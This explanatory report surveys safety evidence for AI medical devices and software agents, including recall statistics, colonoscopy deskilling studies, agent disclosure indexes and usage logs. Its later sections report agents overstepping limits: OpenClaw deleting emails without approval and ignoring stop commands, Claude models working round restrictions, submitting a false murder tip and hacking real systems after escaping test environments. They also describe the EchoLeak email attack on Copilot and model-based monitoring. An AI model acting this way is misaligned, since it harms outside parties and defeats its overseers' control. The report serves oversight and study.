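### What an interval of 0.97 to 10.71 means

Ren and colleagues also looked at usage problems, in which a device is not used as its maker expected, such as when a clinic runs software on a kind of scan it was not designed for. Makers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with reports of such problems, compared with 31 of the other 872. The model's hazard ratio for these devices was 3.33, with a 95% interval from 0.97 to 10.71.

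The unadjusted recall rates differ by a factor of almost 11. The model's estimate is much lower because it adjusts for other device characteristics and pulls uncertain results towards a ratio of 1 (no difference). Pulling uncertain results towards 1 is a sensible precaution when a study examines more than 30 characteristics with only 43 recalled devices.

If the model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies between 0.97 and 10.71. Devices with reported usage problems therefore probably had a higher risk of recall. However, the interval just includes no difference and also includes a tenfold increase, so the result does not establish that usage problems triple the risk.

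Ren and colleagues count a characteristic as associated with recalls if the probability of a higher recall hazard is at least 80%. This is a looser standard than most medical research uses, and their result for missing study information depends on it.

Even a narrow interval would not show that usage problems cause recalls, because the model included whether anyone had ever reported a problem with a device but not whether the report came before the recall. A recall can prompt hospitals to send in reports, and European safety notices often announce the same correction as the recall.

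### Why recalls are an ambiguous measure

A recall happens only if a device has a fault and somebody notices it, reports it and persuades the maker to act. Suppose that ten of 100 scanner models have a dangerous fault and the makers discover eight of those faults, while 20 of 100 diagnostic programs have a dangerous fault and the makers discover four. The scanners will have twice as many recalls as the programs, even though dangerous faults are half as common among them.

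One possible reason for the low recall rate for software is that its errors are harder to notice than hardware faults. Hospital staff can see that a table has jammed or an image is blurred. If a program misses a small tumour, the radiologist may miss it too, and the patient may not learn of the cancer for another year. By then, it is possible that nobody will connect the missed diagnosis with the software.

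Makers can also fix software without anyone recording a recall. Lee and colleagues could count updates only if makers had labelled them as recalls, so a company that repairs its program every month may have fewer recorded recalls than one that announces a single correction.

The same uncertainty affects the result for publicly traded companies, which made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure may lead these companies to release products too early. But large companies may also sell more units, receive more complaints and employ more people to investigate them. Early recalls are equally hard to interpret, because a recall in the first year may mean that the maker tested the device badly or found the fault quickly.

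The time a correction takes is easier to judge. When Lee and colleagues finished their search, 108 of the 182 recall events were still unresolved, including 20 that had been open for more than three years.

Regulators could learn more by requiring makers to keep measuring a device's accuracy after it goes on sale, instead of waiting for somebody to notice a fault. Tinglong Dai, one of Lee's co-authors, suggested to MedTech Dive that the FDA might revoke a clearance after five years if the maker had no public clinical data or other proof that the device worked in practice.

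### What happened when endoscopists worked without AI

AI can also do harm without any fault in the device. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous, and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined what happened when doctors at four Polish clinics worked without this help after becoming used to it.

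The clinics introduced the AI at the end of 2021 for a trial in which it was on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in roughly the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Colonoscopies | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
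|---|---|---|
| Before the clinics had AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% means doctors found adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000 (95% interval 16 to 105 fewer). Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and were less focused without it.

The study was observational, so other changes may have affected the result. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies included in the study almost doubled. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but could not remove every difference between the two groups.

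Detection with the AI on was also slightly lower than before the clinics had it, although that difference could be due to chance. A change in patients or workload would explain this drop more easily than reliance on AI alone, because if reliance were the only cause, detection should have returned to at least its old level when the AI was on.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent examining the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. The initial detection rate was also low compared with the US target of 35%, so the result may not apply to American clinics. Advanced adenomas matter more for cancer risk, and the number found per colonoscopy barely changed.

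A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of patients before AI and 27.2% afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. The seven less experienced doctors found more while they used AI, but showed no lasting gain or loss after adjustment for differences between patients.

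Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their work without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Any loss of attention may therefore be temporary. That would reassure a clinic that gives up AI more than one that uses it every day and has to work without it during a breakdown.

Neither trial settles the matter, but together they show why device law could miss the problem. A maker can prove before clearance that doctors find more growths with its software. If doctors became worse at finding growths without it, the decline would take months to appear and would not lead to a recall, because the software would be working as designed.

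### Chatbots that give health advice

A patient can also get a medical opinion from a general chatbot or agent that no device regulator has reviewed. In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, with some exceptions. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on two of these exceptions, which cover wellness products and software that advises clinicians.

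| Software | Does it fall under device law? |
|---|---|
| A chatbot that encourages exercise or better sleep | No, if its purpose has nothing to do with disease |
| A tool that suggests treatments to doctors | No, if it does not analyse medical images or signals and doctors can check the reasons for its advice themselves |
| An app that its maker offers to patients for diagnosing an illness | Yes, although the FDA may choose not to enforce the rules for low-risk products |
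| A general chatbot or agent that a user asks for a diagnosis | Usually not, if its maker does not intend it for medical use |

The exception for software that advises clinicians does not cover software for patients, because it requires a professional who can judge the advice. A company that sells a symptom checker to the public may therefore need FDA clearance. A general chatbot can answer the same questions without clearance, even though its users are no better able to spot a mistake. The FDA can consider a company's advertising as well as its disclaimers when deciding what a product is for, so a disclaimer does not protect a company that promotes its chatbot for diagnosing illness.

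Much less information is available about how these products fail. Makers of medical devices must report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA, which keeps the reports in a public database. By November 2024, the database contained 489 reports involving 36 of the 691 AI devices cleared by July 2023, including 30 reports of injury and one of death. Makers of chatbots that are not medical devices do not have to file these reports, and those chatbots will never have a device recall, even if they give very bad advice.

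The available evidence comes mostly from experiments and individual cases. Researchers led by the University of Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some people used a language model, and the rest used whatever sources they liked. The models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 35%, and did no better than the other group. They often left out important details when describing the problem to the model, or failed to pick out the right suggestion from its answers. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions.

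This kind of experiment can reveal a weakness, but it can't measure how many people are harmed. Individual cases can show that harm happens, though the evidence is often incomplete. In 2025, doctors in Seattle described a 60-year-old man who had poisoned himself by replacing the salt in his diet with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. They could not establish exactly what ChatGPT had told him because they did not have access to the conversation.

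## Safety documents, usage logs and incidents of software agents

Software agents have no equivalent of the federal crash database or the FDA's recall list. Evidence about their safety comes from what developers publish about their products, what a few companies reveal from their usage logs, and the incidents that happen to become public.

### What developers publish

The 2025 AI Agent Index is the fullest comparison of what developers disclose. Staufer and colleagues looked up 45 facts about each of 30 agents, such as how a user can stop it and what tests its developer has run. They used only information that was public by the end of 2025, and sorted the agents into three groups:

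- **Chat agents**, such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code, which the user instructs in a conversation.
- **Browser agents**, such as Perplexity Comet, which operate websites for the user.
- **Enterprise agents**, such as those that companies build with Microsoft Copilot Studio, which automate business tasks.

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety: guardrails, sandboxing (running the agent in a closed environment), risk evaluation, safety evaluations, third-party testing, benchmarks, rewards for reporting security flaws, and known incidents.

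| Group | Agents | Safety fields with no public information | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | 13 | 69 of 104 | 66% |
| Browser | 5 | 24 of 40 | 60% |
| Chat | 12 | 42 of 96 | 44% |

An earlier version, announced in February 2026 in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, put the share of empty fields at 64% for browser agents, 63% for enterprise agents and 43% for chat agents. The order of browser and enterprise agents means little, because the browser group is so small that three more empty fields would again give it the highest share. In both versions, both groups have a much higher share of empty fields than chat agents.

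The Index suggests that agents from established business software companies do not come with fuller safety documents than new standalone products, even though these companies have large customers and compliance departments. Only four agents had their own system card, a document that describes how the developer tested that agent and what it found: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. None of these is a business suite. Enterprise vendors publish more about data security and compliance certificates, but these do not measure how often an agent makes mistakes such as cancelling the wrong order.

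The amount of safety information available seems to depend more on the developer than on the type of product. Claude Code had information in all eight safety fields, while Manus, another chat agent, had it in only one. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which publish the most about safety, made seven of the 12 chat agents.

Staufer and colleagues' enterprise group is also mixed. It includes SAP and Salesforce products, but also Zapier, n8n and OpenAI's AgentKit, which customers use to connect other companies' software. The 66% figure therefore describes business agents in general and is weaker evidence about a mail program with an added assistant.

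### Missing documents and missing safeguards

An empty field in the Index does not show that the safeguard is missing. The researchers wrote "None found" when they could find no public information, and "None" only when they had confirmed that something did not exist. They did not test the agents.

Business software vendors often show security reports only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. HubSpot, which sells sales and marketing software, hired a company to try to break into its Breeze agents but published neither the method nor the results. Developers had four weeks to correct their entries before publication, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments, so some entries may have gaps because the vendor did not take the time to fill them in.

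A full entry can also be misleading. Known incidents are one of the eight fields, so an agent looks better documented once someone has reported a security problem with it. Eight agents, including Copilot Studio, had such reports.

An undisclosed safeguard may still protect people, but customers comparing products cannot take it into account, nor can researchers or regulators who rely on public documents.

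### How business agents gain autonomy after setup

Many enterprise agents have much more autonomy once they are running than while a customer is designing them. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* puts them at levels 1 to 2 on Feng's autonomy scale during design and levels 3 to 5 after deployment.

Suppose a sales manager builds an agent to answer enquiries. The manager chooses what triggers it, edits its instructions and reads its replies to a few test messages. Once the agent is switched on, it runs on every new enquiry, at any hour. The manager supervised the design closely but may never see most of the replies.

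HubSpot's Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval. Breeze works mostly on the customer's own databases and internal tools, which limits the damage because many of its mistakes stay inside the company.

Browser agents also run at levels 4 to 5, and users of Comet cannot easily step in before it finishes a task. But a person usually starts each task and waits for the result, so somebody is likely to look at it. When a database change triggers a business agent, there may be nobody waiting for the result.

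Stopping a business agent can also be harder. Staufer and colleagues found documented methods for pausing or stopping 20 of the 30 agents. Four autonomous agents had no documented method, and three of those were enterprise products (Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n). On some business platforms, the customer can only stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. A company whose agents handle support requests and invoices may hesitate to do either because of one bad reply.

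### Approval and interruption in real use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the best public evidence on how people supervise agents outside the laboratory. It uses logs from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and a sample of 998,481 actions by agents that customers built on Anthropic's models.

Claude Code asks for permission before each action unless the user switches on automatic approval. Users can also interrupt it while it is working.

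| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and watching might be no worse than approving each action, which let many unrequested actions through in Yan's experiment.

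The Decoder, a technology news site, describes the rise in interruptions as slight. Experienced users still let about 91% of turns run without interrupting. Many interruptions had little to do with safety. In 32% of interruptions, people wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction, in 17% the agent was slow or doing too much, and in 7% they already had enough help to carry on alone. The logs can't be used to count harmful actions that nobody noticed. The agent has probably worked well for people who reach 750 sessions, so some of the difference may come from who keeps using it.

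The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest turns have grown. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

Claude Code also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. These pauses help because they don't depend on anyone paying attention. But they fail when the model is confident and wrong, for example if it misreads an instruction that it doesn't find ambiguous.

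In the sample of customers' agents, a person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of actions. The true share is probably lower, because the AI model used to sort the actions sometimes mislabeled them as having human involvement. Involvement fell from 87% of actions in the simplest tasks to 67% in complex ones, where mistakes are harder to spot. About 8,000 actions in the sample, or 0.8%, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

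Anthropic sells these models and has an interest in showing that people use them responsibly, though it published several unflattering findings. A bigger limitation is that nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where a programmer can run the code to see whether it works. A clinic manager cannot test a message to a patient in the same way.

Cursor, which makes another coding tool, has an AI model review the riskier actions and says that about 7% of chats in this mode lead to an interruption. This is convenient for users, but the low rate could mean either that the agent rarely does anything dangerous or that the reviewing model misses dangerous actions.

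No office suite vendor appears to have published comparable figures. Microsoft has published research on how people use Copilot and how much time it saves them, but not on how often they send its drafts unread. Some of the agents in Anthropic's sample probably run inside business products, but the company cannot link separate actions into sessions for those customers. The only evidence on whether workers still check a mail assistant's replies after a year of use is therefore by analogy, from experiments and from programmers.

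### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions using the emails, files and chats that the employee can open. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft about a flaw that they later named EchoLeak. An outsider could send an employee an email that caused Copilot to leak some of this information, even if the employee didn't click on anything.

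Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found related problems and finished the repair in May. Aim Security published its findings in June. Microsoft said no customers had been affected.

Copilot had little autonomy in the usual sense, because it answered questions and left the employee to act. But it chose which messages to read without supervision. An employee who carefully checked every answer could still have missed the leak.

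Microsoft repaired Copilot on its own servers, so every customer got the fix without installing anything. Customers knew nothing about the flaw until after the repair. Security researchers usually keep a flaw quiet until the vendor has fixed it, so that attackers do not learn of it first, but this meant that for about four months no customer could decide to switch Copilot off in response to the flaw.

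### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a free agent that people install on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps. Depending on what its owner allows, it can read email, run programs and delete files. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released it under another name in November 2025, and its popularity grew rapidly in late January 2026. That was too late for the Index to include it, although Staufer and colleagues mention it as a reason for growing concern about agents.

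Its users can give it new abilities by installing add-ons from a public marketplace. In early February, Koi Security reported that 341 of the 2,857 add-ons it checked were malicious. Many were designed to steal passwords or cryptocurrency. The project soon began scanning add-ons for malware, but it could not remove malicious ones that people had already installed on their computers.

Later that month, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described a failure that involved no attacker. Yue had asked OpenClaw to look through an inbox and suggest what to delete, but to do nothing without approval. The agent began deleting messages anyway. Yue told it to stop from a phone, but it ignored the instructions, and Yue had to run to the computer to shut it down. The agent had apparently lost the original instruction when it condensed a long conversation to save space.

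Yue was an expert and noticed at once, but still lost emails. The incident supports Nannini and colleagues' argument that a written instruction is not a security control. If Yue had given the agent permission to read messages but not to delete them, it could not have deleted any, even after losing the instruction.

Nobody could enforce a recall of OpenClaw, because its code is public and people can keep running old or altered copies whatever its creator, Peter Steinberger, does. A company that supplies the underlying model could cut off the agent's access, but owners can switch to a different model. Some employers banned OpenClaw from work computers, which is perhaps the closest it came to a recall.

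### Claude and the false police tip

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had done things on real websites that nobody had intended. They had:

- run commands on someone else's server;
- submitted a sensitive form;
- reached data that they should have needed a fee or an access token to see;
- got round the limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

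Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and described the real-world impact as minimal. In most of the cases, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

The false police tip was different because no restriction prevented it. On 18 July, Anthropic was using Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page had a form for information about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, and submitted the form. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police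 a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

The police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic contacted them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators.

Bot Mutiny, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police say they heard about it nine days later, on 7 October, but Anthropic says it was 8 October. The police department called the delay "unacceptable".

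A spam filter prevented the harm here, without anyone knowing that an AI model had written the message. Website owners often cannot tell. Staufer and colleagues found that 21 of their 30 agents had no documented practice of identifying themselves as AI, and that six used technical settings that made them look like human visitors. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests so that websites could verify their source. A website owner who cannot tell that an agent sent a false message has nobody to report it to.

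Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. It could act quickly because it controlled the models, the tests and the computers they ran on. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the voluntary disclosure but argued that it showed the need for independent verification.

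| Case | Who noticed | How soon | Who learned of it next | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Outside researchers | Before any known attack | Microsoft, then the public about five months later | Microsoft, for all customers |
| OpenClaw's malicious add-ons | Outside researchers | Within days or weeks | The public | The marketplace, for new downloads; each owner, for installed copies |
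| OpenClaw and the inbox | The user | Immediately | The public, from the user's own account | The user, at the computer |
| The false police tip | Anthropic | After 72 days | The police, nine or ten days later | Anthropic |

No regulator found the problem in any of these cases. How quickly it was fixed depended more on where the agent ran than on whether it was built into a familiar product. Microsoft and Anthropic could change software on computers they controlled, but OpenClaw's developers could not. ChatGPT Agent is a standalone product, but it runs on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI could fix it for everyone, as Microsoft did with Copilot.

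### Security tests that reached real companies

Anthropic considers the October cases much less serious than several that became known over the summer. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that this prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic found three in which Claude had gained access to real organisations' systems.

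The review missed a fourth case, which dated from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found it about seven months later, in August, while collecting records to share with METR. In all four cases, the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but an error in the test setup had given it access.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious, but it relied on a Claude model to judge the behaviour of Claude models.

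According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission may have no power over a test that goes wrong, even if it harms an outside company.

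Formal investigations would let an outside authority demand records that the companies have so far published only by choice. But the Commission's powers over model providers would not extend to a small company that built a dangerous agent on someone else's model.

### How many people each kind of agent reaches

An office suite can give millions of users a new function they never asked for. People who choose to use a standalone agent may know more about its risks, but they may also give it wider permissions.

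A product that fails less often can still cause more harm if it has many more users. Suppose a vendor adds automatic replies to an office suite used daily by ten million workers, and the function sends one seriously wrong email per 100,000 days of use. That makes 100 bad emails a day. Suppose also that a standalone agent has 200,000 daily users and fails once per 5,000 days of use, which makes 40 failures a day. If the failures are equally bad, the suite causes more harm in total, even though each user of the standalone agent faces 20 times the risk.

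The safety gaps may not be equally serious in standalone agents and in assistants added to existing products. OpenClaw can delete files and run programs, while a mail assistant may only be able to send messages. But permissions in an office suite are often broader than they appear, as the EchoLeak vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot showed. Copilot could read whatever the employee using it could read, which for a senior manager may be most of the company's confidential files.

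Not every function in an office suite reaches all of the suite's users. Microsoft said in January 2026 that customers had paid for 15 million Copilot seats, compared with more than 450 million business subscriptions to Microsoft 365. An administrator can also turn off a suite function for a whole company, but may not know which employees have installed a standalone agent.

### Why incident counts cannot give rates

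Incident rates in two of the summer's test results differ by a factor of nearly 10,000. In a hacking exercise set by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic found three incidents in its first review of 141,006 runs, or about 0.002%.

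The difference is weak evidence of how dangerous either set of models was. The institute had deliberately connected its test to the internet and switched off the safeguards that come with released models. Anthropic's 141,006 runs were those in which the company believed at the time that Claude could have got online, whether or not Claude tried. The institute and Anthropic also defined an incident differently. Neither count measures how often incidents happen in ordinary use, such as when someone asks an agent to book a flight.

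Nobody outside the vendors even knows how many tasks agents perform in everyday use, such as how many emails Copilot has summarised or how many inboxes OpenClaw has tidied. Outside researchers therefore cannot calculate failures per task, as they can calculate Waymo's crashes per mile.

The number of known failures depends heavily on who looks for them. Anthropic found its fourth break-in only because it was preparing records for an outside evaluator, and it found the police tip more than two months late, in logs it already had. A company that searches hundreds of millions of records and publishes the results will appear to have more incidents than one that does neither, just as Tesla reports far more driver-assistance crashes than carmakers that collect little data.

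This makes the two routes especially hard to compare. Outside researchers found EchoLeak by looking for a security flaw, without access to customers' logs. If Copilot has misread genuine emails and led people to act on the mistakes, the evidence is scattered among thousands of companies, most of which have no reason to publish it. Office suites have few publicly reported incidents, but no office-suite vendor has published a search of its assistant's records like the one Anthropic carried out.
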